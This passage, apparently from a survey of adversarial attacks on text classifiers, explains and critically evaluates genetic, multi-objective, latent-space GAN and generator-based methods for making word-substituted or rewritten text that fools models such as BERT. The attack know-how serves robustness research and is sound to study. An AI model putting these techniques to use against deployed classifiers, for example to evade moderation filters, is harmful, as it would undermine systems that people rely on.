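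Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, do without confidence scores by working backwards. They first produce a text that fools the victim model, however clumsy it is, and then evolve it back towards the original. Each query is useful because the returned label shows whether a more faithful text still fools the model. The attacker can measure similarity to the original without querying the model.

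The attack has three stages:

1. It replaces words at random until the label changes, up to 30% of the text. The substitutes come from the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding and must be the same part of speech. If the label never changes, the attack fails.
2. It tries putting back each original word on its own and ranks the ones that leave the label wrong by how much they improve similarity. It then restores them in that order and stops before the victim's answer would become correct again.
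3. It runs a genetic algorithm with 30 texts for up to 100 generations. Fitness is the similarity between the altered text and the original, measured by a network that turns sentences into vectors. Every text in the population must fool the victim.

In the third stage, mutation first tries to restore the original word. If that would make the victim's output correct, it tries every synonym and keeps the one that brings the text closest to the original while still fooling the victim. Crossover mixes two parents word by word, as before, and the algorithm discards children that fail to fool the victim.

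The 2018 attack made success the fitness score and treated similarity as a constraint. Maheshwary and colleagues swapped the two. They also measured what each stage contributed in attacks on BERT, with similarity on a scale where 1 is identical:

| Stages used | IMDB words changed | IMDB similarity | SNLI words changed | SNLI similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 0.60 | 34.6% | 0.22 |
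| Random start, then restoring words | 6.0% | 0.80 | 21.0% | 0.26 |
| Random start, then genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 0.81 | 18.0% | 0.37 |
| All three | 3.1% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 0.45 |

On film reviews, most of the improvement comes from restoring original words, though the genetic algorithm then halves the number of changes again. On entailment, similarity stays low even after all three stages.

The complete attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% on film reviews, from 89.1% to 5.2% on entailment, and from 94.2% to 5.8% on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. TextFooler has more information because it uses the victim's scores, but it did better only on entailment, leaving BERT with 13.6%, 4.0% and 12.5% on the same three tasks.

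Maheshwary and colleagues state that they changed fewer words than the swarm attack on both film reviews and entailment. By their own figures, this is not true for entailment, where their attack on BERT changed 16.7% of the words and the swarm changed 11.7%. Their attack succeeded more often, at 94.8% against 78.9%, but it could produce any wrong label, while the swarm had to produce a chosen one.

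Readers gave the original label to 96% of the altered film reviews and 92% of the altered entailment pairs. In a later test of the same attack on single-sentence reviews, the figure was only 63%. Length probably explains part of the gap, since a longer review gives a reader confused by one odd word plenty of other evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

An attacker who can't query the victim might build texts against another model and hope that they transfer. This rarely worked on film reviews, where two other models still correctly labelled 85.0% and 86.9% of the texts made for BERT. On entailment, the figures were 53.0% and 38.5%. Edits that change the correct answer would also produce high transfer, because an accurate model's output should change too. The entailment edits had a similarity of 0.45, so some of them may have changed the correct answer.

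### Rewarding success and similarity together

A third option is to treat success and similarity as separate goals. This requires a way to compare a text that is very effective but clumsy with one that is faithful but less effective. One text dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of texts that no other text dominates, so a text on the front that is better than another on one measure must be worse on at least one other.

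Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, use NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for multi-objective optimization. They score each text on the change in the victim's probabilities, the overlap with the original's words in the same positions, and the similarity of the two texts' sentence vectors. NSGA-II then keeps 64 texts from the parents and children combined. It ranks texts higher when fewer others dominate them, and breaks ties in favour of texts in less crowded parts of the front, which keeps the population varied.

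The final population still contains many texts, each balancing the qualities differently. To pick one, the attack multiplies each text's two similarity scores and divides by a penalty for text that is unlikely under a language model. The choice therefore depends on how much weight the designers give each quality.

This attack succeeded less often than the others. With word swaps alone, its average success rate across three victim models was 50% on SST-2 and 27% on IMDB. Allowing typing errors as well raised the averages to 65.67% and 36.45%.

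Two features of the design may help explain this. The unaltered text has perfect similarity, so nothing can dominate it, and harmless near-copies can take up places in the population. The success score also uses the absolute change in probability, so if the victim model gives a 78% probability that a review is negative, an edit that raises this to 98% scores as well as one that lowers it to 58%. However, Mathai and colleagues found that 94% of readers gave the altered and original texts the same label.

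HydraText, introduced in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), avoids a final choice between compromises. It mainly tries to fool the victim model and change as few words as possible, and uses similarity of meaning only to break ties. For the first objective, a text that fails scores one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and every text that succeeds scores exactly 1, whatever probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

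Suppose the population for a film review holds four texts:

| Words changed | Success score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 (fools the victim) |

A new text with three changes and a score of 0.40 is worse than the two-change text on both measures, so the algorithm discards it. A new text that fools the victim with three changes replaces the one with four. The population can therefore never hold more than one successful text, and that text is the result. The unsuccessful texts with fewer changes serve as starting points for a better one.

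In each generation, HydraText picks a text at random and makes three children from it, one by adding a swap, one by undoing a swap and one by exchanging one substitute for another. It does not use crossover, which the 2018 attack relied on to undo changes.

With hard-label access, HydraText can't calculate the success score for a failed text, so it favors texts with more changed words, which are usually closer to fooling the victim. Until the label changes, this conflicts with its other main goal of changing few words. The algorithm therefore tries random swaps until the label changes, then reduces the number of swaps.

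Liu and colleagues compared all of these attacks except the NSGA-II one, counting any wrong label as a success. Their results against BERT, with the share of words changed in brackets, were:

| Attack | What it sees | IMDB reviews | AG News | SNLI entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | Scores | 77.7% (10.4%) | 34.8% (12.8%) | 59.8% (11.2%) |
| Particle swarm | Scores | 99.9% (4.5%) | 66.4% (13.6%) | 91.9% (11.3%) |
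| HydraText | Scores | 100% (3.7%) | 75.0% (11.7%) | 92.2% (10.3%) |
| Hard-label genetic attack | Label only | 99.7% (5.7%) | 91.3% (11.9%) | 89.0% (11.5%) |
| HydraText | Label only | 99.95% (4.0%) | 96.3% (8.7%) | 94.9% (9.9%) |

HydraText did better on news in the hard-label test than in the score-based test, even though it received only the model's predicted label and not its scores. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues gave it sememes in the score-based test and synonyms from the embedding in the hard-label test, to match the attacks it was compared with. The hard-label attack of Maheshwary and colleagues allows up to 50 synonyms per word. As with the swarm, the choice of substitutes seems to have mattered more than the search, and here it may even have outweighed the loss of the scores.

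HydraText's advantage over the swarm attack is clearer in the quality of the texts than in the success rate. One negative review called a film "as saccharine as it is disposable". HydraText changed "disposable" to "expendable", which keeps the insult. The swarm attack changed it to "convenient" and the hard-label genetic attack changed it to "usable", and both changes lose the insult.

Five volunteers labelled texts from the three attacks, and gave the original label to 77.78% of HydraText's texts, 66.67% of the swarm attack's and 62.96% of the hard-label genetic attack's. Liu and colleagues mention 400 texts, but the percentages match 21, 18 and 17 out of 27. If the samples were that small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

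### GAversary, a genetic attack from 2026

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to a genetic algorithm that uses the victim's scores. Their attack, GAversary, stores each candidate as a list of edits instead of a full text. For the sentence "green grapes are very tasty", the list might be "word 2: apples; word 4: highly".

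In crossover, each edit from either parent has a 50% chance of being copied to the child. If both parents have edited the same word, the child gets one of the two versions. These are the same odds as mixing full texts word by word, so the list of edits saves memory and computation without changing the search much. A bigger difference is that each candidate in the first population has up to five edits instead of one.

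GAversary's main novelty is how it finds substitutes. It hides the word it will replace and uses up to four words on either side to estimate an embedding for the gap, rather than looking for words close to the original. It then takes the words nearest to that estimate and keeps the one that most helps the attack. In "The quick brown fox ___ over the lazy dog", it looks for words that fit the gap, whether or not they mean "jumped".

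A substitute word can fit the context and still change the meaning. For example, "brilliant" and "dreadful" both fit in "The acting was ___". GAversary adds no check on meaning or part of speech. Many of its published substitutes are near-synonyms, but others are plainly wrong.

Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, and A2T, which uses gradients to decide which words to replace. The film reviews in this test are single sentences of about 20 words. The table gives the victims' accuracy:

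| Task and victim | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, WordCNN | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| Film reviews, WordLSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| AG News, WordCNN | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| AG News, WordLSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| AG News, BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

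GAversary did the most damage in every case, but it also changed 1.5 to 2 times as many words. On film reviews with WordCNN, a small convolutional network, it changed 21.4% of words, compared with 12.9% for BAE. BAE also requires a minimum sentence similarity, according to Morris and colleagues, while GAversary does not. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of GAversary's advantage comes from the genetic search. No human readers checked whether the original labels still fit the altered texts.

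The settings are also unclear. The paper's text gives a population of 60, but its table of settings gives 20.

Singh and colleagues didn't test GAversary against the earlier population-based attacks, and the published figures suggest that it would not have beaten all of them. On AG News, GAversary left BERT with 73.2% accuracy after changing 12.3% of the words. Maheshwary and colleagues' hard-label attack had left another BERT model with 5.8% accuracy after changing 12.2%. GAversary makes far fewer queries, which may account for much of that gap.

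## How a GAN-based attack searches among sentences

All the attacks described so far keep the original text and swap some of its words. Zhao, Dua and Singh designed one that writes a new sentence instead. It converts the original sentence into a vector of 100 numbers, changes those numbers slightly, and uses a generative model to turn the result back into words. The words, length and structure of the sentence can all change. The generative model has learned from real sentences, so its output should read like a real sentence. The attack also assumes that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the meaning.

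### How a GAN learns

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The training objective is:

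min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E means an average, over real samples x in the first term and random vectors z in the second. The expression is large when the discriminator classifies both real and generated samples correctly. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the expression's value and adjusting the generator to lower it.

On the generator's turn, the gradient passes backwards through the discriminator. For an image, it shows how each pixel should change to make the picture look more real, and training adjusts the generator's weights accordingly. In theory, training ends when generated samples follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, explains that only the generator is needed after that.

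Training often goes wrong. Early samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives a sample a 1% chance of being real, the gradient that reaches the generator is only about a hundredth of its full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this by training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which restores nearly all of the gradient's strength. Another common failure is mode collapse, where the generator produces the same few outputs whatever vector it receives.

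Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator with a critic f, which gives each sample a score instead of a probability:

min_G max_f E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

The critic's score may not change faster than the sample does, so its slope is at most 1. Without that limit, training could widen the gap forever by scaling up all the scores. With it, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If the generated samples were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape the pile into the distribution of real samples. For example, if all the real samples were at 0 on a line and all the generated ones at 3, the best critic would give each point x a score of −x, and the gap would be 3.

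The Wasserstein distance gives the generator a useful gradient even when its samples look nothing like the real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine real data spread along one line and generated data along a parallel line at a distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it falls steadily as the lines get closer. The measure behind the original objective has the same value for every θ except 0, so it doesn't show whether the generator is improving.

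"Wasserstein GAN" limits the critic's slope by moving any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 back to the nearest limit. The paper calls this "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope, but it worked well enough.

### Why words block the gradient

At each position, a text generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the most likely one. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.50 and "cat" 0.30. A small adjustment to the weights might change these to 0.49 and 0.31, but the output is still "dog", so the critic's score stays the same. The output changes to "cat" only after enough adjustments make it the more likely word. The derivative of a step function like this is zero almost everywhere, as *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out, so the gradient gives no information about how to improve the generator.

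One workaround is to skip choosing a word and give the discriminator the probabilities directly. But in this form, a real sentence has a 1 for each actual word and a 0 for every other, while a generated one contains fractions. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) warns that a discriminator might quickly learn to reject anything that isn't made of ones and zeros. It could do that without learning anything about language, and its gradients would then be meaningless.

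*Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, sorts the solutions into three types. The first uses reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward. The second replaces the choice of words with a smooth approximation. The third, which Zhao, Dua and Singh used, moves the GAN into a latent space, where it works only with vectors.

### Training the GAN on sentence codes

Their attack builds on the adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), which a different Zhao, with Kim and colleagues, developed in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017). An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a sentence into a code, here a list of 300 numbers, and the decoder tries to reproduce the sentence from the code. ARAE adds a generator, which turns 100 random numbers into a code of the same kind, and a critic that scores codes.

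Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder so that the decoder gives a higher probability to the words of the original sentence.
2. Adjust the critic to widen the gap between its scores for codes of real sentences and for codes from the generator.
3. Adjust the generator and the encoder to narrow that gap.

The critic receives codes rather than words. A code can change by any small amount, so the gradient can pass from the critic to the generator. Words matter only in the first step, where the correct ones are already known, so training can raise their probabilities without having to choose a word. The third step involves the encoder because the generator's task is easier if the real codes have a simple distribution.

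After training, the system can write a sentence from scratch by drawing 100 numbers from a normal distribution. The generator turns these numbers into a code, and the decoder turns the code into words.

A plain autoencoder can reproduce sentences well even if its codes are in no useful order, with similar sentences far apart. To find out whether the GAN helped, Zhao, Kim and colleagues shuffled some words of a sentence before encoding it and measured how badly the decoder then predicted the original:

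| Word swaps | Error of ARAE | Error of the plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 5.39 | 6.61 |
| 4 | 7.47 | 9.97 |

ARAE is worse at copying an intact sentence but better at restoring a scrambled one. It turned "A woman sunglasses wearing" back into "A woman wearing sunglasses". But when the researchers scrambled "Pets galloping down the street", it produced "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine", which is grammatical but changes what the pets are doing and adds a ravine.

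### From a sentence back to its vector

The generator only maps a random vector to a code. An attacker starts with a particular sentence and needs to find the vector that would produce it, so Zhao, Dua and Singh trained another network, the inverter, to map a code back to a vector.

Write c for the code of a sentence, I for the inverter and JSD for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The inverter's training minimizes the sum of two averages:

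E‖G(I(c)) − c‖ + E[JSD(z, I(G(z)))]

The first part takes the code of a real sentence, converts it to a vector and back, and penalizes any difference from the original code. The second part takes a random vector and converts it to a code and back. It encourages the inverter to place its vectors where the random ones lie, because the generator was trained only on vectors from that region.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to the training of CycleGAN, an image-translation model that is also penalized when translating an image and then translating it back doesn't recover the original. But here the generator is already trained, and only the inverter changes during training.

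The attack can now define what it is looking for. Let z′ = I(x) be the vector for the original sentence x (the encoder and decoder are left out to keep the notation short). The adversarial sentence x* is:

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector z̃ closest to z′ for which f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

In other words, the attack wants the nearest vector whose sentence gets a different answer from the victim.

The formula measures distance from z′, which may not decode to exactly the original sentence. If inverting and decoding the sentence has already changed a word, that change adds nothing to the distance. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that the inverter's accuracy matters and found that fine-tuning its vector for each input could improve the results.

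### Two ways to search

The attack cannot compute the nearest such vector directly, so it samples vectors around z′, decodes each one and queries the victim model with the result. It needs only the model's predicted label, not its probabilities.

The simpler procedure searches outwards from z′ in shells. It first samples vectors at distances between 0 and 0.01 from z′ (100 of them in the text experiments). If none of the resulting sentences changes the victim's answer, it moves on to distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. When a shell yields one or more sentences that change the answer, the procedure returns the one whose vector is closest to z′.

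In this example, the premise is that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". The correct label is contradiction. A search against an LSTM classifier might go as follows. The last sentence and the classifier's response to it come from the paper, and the rest is invented.

| Distance from z′ | What the samples decode to | LSTM's answer |
|---|---|---|
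| 0 to 0.01 | "The man is walking his dog", every time | Contradiction |
| 0.06 to 0.07 | Mostly the original, sometimes "A man is walking his dog" | Contradiction |
| 0.12 to 0.13 | Several variants, including "The man is walking a dog" | Contradiction |
| 0.13 to 0.14 | "The person is walking a dog", among others | Entailment |

If two vectors in the last shell changed the answer, one at 0.134 and one at 0.138, the search would return the sentence from the vector at 0.134. The earliest shells are likely to produce no new sentences, because a large set of latent vectors may decode to the same words (*Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis*, 2021).

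The other procedure works from coarse to fine, and was about four times faster with similar results. It begins by sampling a wide range of distances, such as 0 to 1. If the closest success is at 0.6, it samples again between 0 and 0.6. If that gives a success at 0.3 but the next round, between 0 and 0.3, finds nothing, it samples the outer half of that range, from 0.15 to 0.3, and keeps halving the range until it succeeds or the range is thinner than 0.01. Finally, it searches inwards from the closest success in thin shells, and stops after a fixed number of consecutive shells without a success.

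Both procedures can miss the nearest vector, because 100 samples cover very little of a shell in 100 dimensions. The distance they return is therefore an upper limit on the distance to that vector.

### What the attack achieved on entailment

Zhao, Dua and Singh trained the system on SNLI sentences of up to ten words. They attacked three entailment classifiers of their own, changing only the hypothesis. One averages the embeddings of the words, one is an LSTM, and the third, a TreeLSTM, follows each sentence's grammatical structure. The table gives results for 1,260 test sentences. The last two columns come from a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question:

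| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance | Needed the largest step | Rated grammatical | Rated similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% | – | – |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% | 78% | 58% |

The more accurate the classifier, the further the search had to go to change its answer. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers also trained 80 classifiers of handwritten digits and found a strong correlation between accuracy and search distance. They suggest using the average search distance to compare models when no labelled data is available.

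That is a sensible use of the method, but it's different from producing adversarial text. A perfect classifier changes its answer only when the correct answer changes. The search would still find a sentence with a different answer, but that answer would be right, so the sentence wouldn't be adversarial. The distance would still be a fair measure of the classifier's robustness. The paper doesn't give a success rate, which wouldn't be meaningful for a search that continues until the answer changes.

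The pilot ratings are consistent with this. Raters judged the sentences that changed the TreeLSTM's answer grammatical slightly less often than the others, but with about 80 ratings per figure, the eight-point gap could be chance. The gap in similarity was much larger, and raters found these sentences similar to the original only 58% of the time. The TreeLSTM, the more accurate victim, was the better test of the attack, and against it the attack often produced sentences unlike the original. Raters weren't asked whether the original label still applied, so we don't know whether these texts are valid. They also didn't rate ordinary SNLI sentences, which aren't always grammatical.

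In a second published example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", which is neutral. The three results differ in an instructive way:

- Against the LSTM, the attack produced "The man is crying in the woods", and the answer went from neutral to contradiction. This is a real error, since the man may well be crying.
- Against the TreeLSTM, it produced "The man is lost in a bed", and the answer again went from neutral to contradiction. But a man who is walking among trees isn't in a bed, so the new answer is correct.
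- Against the averaged embeddings, it produced "The man is lost at the woods", and the answer went from contradiction to neutral. The classifier was wrong about the original sentence, and the attack corrected it.

Only the first of these is an adversarial text in the usual sense.

OpenAttack's version of the attack behaves differently from the original. For SNLI, it adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to each number in the vector. It tries ten samples per round, doubles the range after each round, and gives up after six rounds. If the vector has 100 numbers, even the first round moves it by about 0.29 on average, further than the original search typically needed to go against the TreeLSTM. For film reviews, which are the default, the library does no search in the latent space. It passes the sentence once through the autoencoder with some noise and returns the output if it meets the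 goal. A poor score for this attack in a comparison based on OpenAttack may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

### Do nearby vectors mean similar sentences?

Zhao, Dua and Singh published sentences that their system produced by changing a vector, without any victim model involved. Starting from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", they got five variations. The first only dropped the stage. The next three replaced the electric guitar with an acoustic one, an accordion and an unspecified electronic device, and the last had the man "playing with an elephant".

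They describe these sentences as grammatical and close in meaning to the original. The first is close, but the last plainly isn't. Much of what the sentences share is the pattern "A man is playing", which suggests that the vectors capture a sentence's form better than its content. That would not be surprising, because the autoencoder is trained to reproduce the exact words. The penalty for a wrong word doesn't depend on how close it is in meaning to the right one, so replacing "guitar" with "accordion" counts as much as replacing it with "elephant".

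The drift is worst when the search has to go far. In the grilling example, the LSTM changed its answer when "The man is walking his dog" became "The person is walking a dog", but the TreeLSTM didn't until the sentence was "A man is winning a race". Yet these steps are small for the latent space. The average step against the TreeLSTM was 0.26, while two vectors drawn at random from a 100-dimensional normal distribution are typically about 14 apart. If the race sentence was typical, moving less than 2% of the distance between two random sentences was enough to replace nearly everything in the original.

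Zhao, Kim and colleagues showed something similar when they moved in a straight line between two vectors and decoded points along the way. In one series, the sentence changed from "A lady is outside on a racetrack" to "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting" in a single step, then stayed the same for three points in a row. So a step of a given size might change nothing, or might change the subject, the number of people and the place at once. This happens because the decoder has to choose words, which also prevented the use of the gradient.

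There is also some evidence that the latent space is meaningfully organized. The same researchers took sentences with one main verb, such as "sleeping", subtracted the average vector for that verb and added the average for "walking". For 85% of the sentences, at least one of 100 decoded samples then had the new verb. They also found that sentences within a few edits of each other had much more similar codes than in a plain autoencoder.

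But an attack also needs similar sentences to be closer to the original than unrelated ones are. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) tested this on Yelp reviews. For each review sentence, the researchers took the ten sentences with the most similar wording and checked how many were also among its nearest neighbours in the latent space. For ARAE, less than 1% were. Both findings can be true if all the codes are crowded together, so that unrelated sentences have similar codes too. The Yelp test is limited evidence about the attack, because it measures shared words rather than meaning, and the attack searches among the generator's input vectors, not the codes. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that a search around a sentence will mostly find similar sentences.

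The researchers got better results by deleting random words from each sentence and training a different autoencoder to restore the original. This training favours similar codes for sentences that share words. Sentences with neighbouring codes tended to share key words such as "attentive", whereas the same model trained without the deletions sometimes placed entirely unrelated sentences together.

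Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, also argue that attacks that work in a representation space often produce outputs unrelated to the input. They give two examples from the attack of Zhao, Dua and Singh, which changed "a girl is playing at a looking man" to "a white preforming is lying on a beach" and a phrase about two friends waiting together for a family to "the two workers are married".

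These examples are worse than anything in the original paper, but there are only two of them. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they left the GAN attack out of their measurements of fluency and diversity, so we don't know how typical the examples are. The original sentences are also strange. "A girl is playing at a looking man" reads more like the output of a text GAN than a crowd worker's description of a photo. If a GAN did produce it, some of the errors may have been there before the search began.

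Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that their method assumes the correct class stays the same when the change is small, and that large changes sometimes produced sentences that seemed to belong to a different class. They defend the method by arguing that a classifier is robust if only such large changes can fool it. This argument supports their distance measure, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs the text to keep its meaning.

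### How good text GANs were, and what replaced them

The attack can't produce better sentences than its generative model can, and those from text GANs were never very good. Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) said in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* that text GANs lagged far behind models trained by maximum likelihood, which learn to give high probability to real text, usually by predicting each next word. Some of ARAE's own samples are odd or ungrammatical, including "A woman is trying on a microscope", "Monks are running in court" and "The Two boys in glasses are all girl".

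Zhao, Kim and colleagues measured this with perplexity. ARAE's sentences scored 44.3, compared with 18.8 for an ordinary language model of the same size. To test variety, the researchers trained a new language model on the generated sentences and measured its perplexity on real ones. ARAE did slightly better on this test (82.2 compared with 90.6). The attack's sentences are probably more fluent than these random samples, since the search starts from the vector of a sentence that someone wrote.

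The most thorough comparison is by Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*. Earlier papers had often reported that GANs wrote better sentences than ordinary language models, but ignored how varied the sentences were. A model that writes one good sentence over and over can get a perfect score for quality. Lowering an ordinary language model's temperature setting makes it favour the most likely words, which raises quality but reduces variety. In a test with artificial text, where a lower score means higher quality, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4.

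Caccia and colleagues then compared the models across a range of temperatures, so that they could match them for variety. The ordinary models outperformed the GANs throughout, and were also easier to train and took less computation to train. Most of the official GAN programs they tried were prone to extreme mode collapse. They didn't test ARAE, but their results removed much of the reason for using GANs to write text.

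Text length also limited these attacks. Zhao, Kim and colleagues tested ARAE only on short sentences and said that longer documents remained an open problem. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) extended ARAE and a related model, but found that its versions still handled long sentences poorly. An attack that works on ten words is of little use on a 100-word film review, the kind of text on which the genetic attacks did best.

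Language models that predict the next word have since taken over text generation, but ARAE gave an attacker a single vector that represents the whole sentence and can be nudged in any direction. Zhao, Kim and colleagues conceded that ordinary language models may estimate the probability of text better, but noted that using one to move smoothly between sentences would require searching through combinations of words.

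This made ARAE useful for at least one other kind of attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) uses it to write a trigger, a short phrase that causes errors when an attacker puts it in front of any input. This white-box attack follows the gradient of the victim's error through the latent space instead of sampling at random. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), an earlier method updated the words of a trigger separately and produced nonsense, while ARAE generates them together. Drift does much less harm here because the phrase has no original meaning to preserve. It only has to be fluent and leave the correct label of the text that follows unchanged.

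## Generators trained to write adversarial text directly

Apart from the triggers made with ARAE, every attack described so far runs a new search for each text. An attacker can instead train a generative model against the victim once, until most of the generated text is adversarial, and then produce each new text with a single pass through the generator. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) built such a generator in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. They wanted adversarial texts in bulk, and argued that attacks which edit existing texts can't supply them because labelled texts are always scarce.

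### Training against the victim

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoder in ARAE. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in a text's code z, and the model then draws z at random:

z = μ + σ · ε, where ε is standard normal noise

A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution, so after training the decoder can turn new random samples from that normal distribution into plausible text. "Conditional" means the decoder also receives a label, such as "positive", that sets the sentiment of its output.

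Ren and colleagues first trained this model on film reviews in the ordinary way. Then they connected it to the victim, a small convolutional network called TextCNN, froze the victim's weights, and continued training the generator with three kinds of loss:

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σₖ L_disc,k

- L_VAE is low when the decoder reproduces the original review and the distributions of z stay close to normal.
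- L_adv is −log P(t), where P(t) is the probability that the victim gives to the wrong label t. For a review that should be positive, t is "negative". The loss is 3.0 when the victim gives "negative" a probability of 5%, and 0.1 when it gives 90%.
- L_disc,k comes from a separate discriminator for each class k, trained against the generator as in a GAN. The one for "positive" compares real positive reviews with generated ones that have that label.

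The weight φ sets how much fooling the victim counts. Raising it increased the success rate but made the texts less fluent.

An attacker can use the trained generator in two ways. They can encode an existing review and decode it with its true label to get an altered version, or they can draw z at random, pick a label and decode a new review. Neither method requires querying the victim.

### Letting the gradient through a choice of words

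The gradient of L_adv can't pass through the choice of a word, a problem that also held back text GANs. ARAE avoids this problem by working with codes, but that doesn't help here because a sentiment classifier takes words as input.

Ren and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice of one word with a smooth approximation. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) gives the formula for a vocabulary of K words with scores u₁ to u_K:

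yᵢ = exp((uᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Each gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each word's chance of getting the highest noisy score is exactly its probability. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single word.

Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "horse" 0.2, and ignore the noise. At a temperature of 1, y has those same values. At 0.5, the share of "dog" rises to 0.66, and at 0.1 it is 0.99. The victim receives a blend of the three words' embeddings in these proportions. If training makes "cat" slightly more likely, the blend and the victim's output both change slightly, which gives a usable gradient.

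The drawback is that the generator is trained by attacking the victim with blends of words, but its finished text has to consist of actual words. A low temperature brings the blends closer to single words, but a blend that is 99% "dog" usually barely responds to small changes, which brings back the original problem. A common variant gives the victim the single chosen word and uses the blend only to compute the gradient.

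### Why the generator needs discriminators

When rewriting existing reviews, the generator fooled the victim 87.1% of the time on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% of the time on IMDB. TextBugger, which misspells important words or replaces them with synonyms, fooled it 85.1% and 90.5% of the time.

Ren and colleagues describe their texts as meaningful and fluent, but their own example only partly supports this. In a negative IMDB review, the generator changed "read the novel" to "love the book", which is acceptable, but it also changed "saw the movie" to the nonsensical "read this movie". The review is still negative, since it ends with "i think it sucks", but the victim model classified it as positive with 94% confidence.

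The most informative experiment removed the discriminators. The researchers judged validity by hand, on samples of 100 texts:

| Reviews | Discriminators | Success rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |

Removing the discriminators slightly raised the attack's success rate, but most of the "adversarial" texts generated without them really did express the other sentiment, so the victim model classified them correctly.

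For example, changing the positive review "a warm film with a clever ending" to "a bad film with a bad ending" makes the victim model classify it as negative, which lowers L_adv. L_VAE rises only a little because five of the seven words are still correct. Neither loss measures whether a person would still call the review positive. Ren and colleagues say that inserting words like "bad" is the easiest way for the generator to lower its loss.

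The discriminators discourage that, because real positive reviews seldom call a film bad. In effect, they check the sentiment independently of the victim model. They also made the text much more fluent, with a reported perplexity on Rotten Tomatoes of 2.79 with them and 7.32 without them. The paper's formula leaves out the usual exponential, so if the logarithms are natural, those figures correspond to about 16 and 1,500 on the normal scale.

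For texts written from scratch, the success rate is how often the victim model's classification differs from the label given to the generator. The generated text doesn't always match that label's sentiment, so some of the counted successes may be texts that the victim classified correctly. Even the plain autoencoder, with no adversarial training, had a success rate of 10.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB.

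### Changing something that shouldn't matter

CAT-Gen, the 2020 method of Wang and colleagues, tries to protect the label by changing only an attribute that has no bearing on it. Their victim judged the sentiment of short Amazon reviews, and the attribute was the product category, of which there were ten. The method has three stages:

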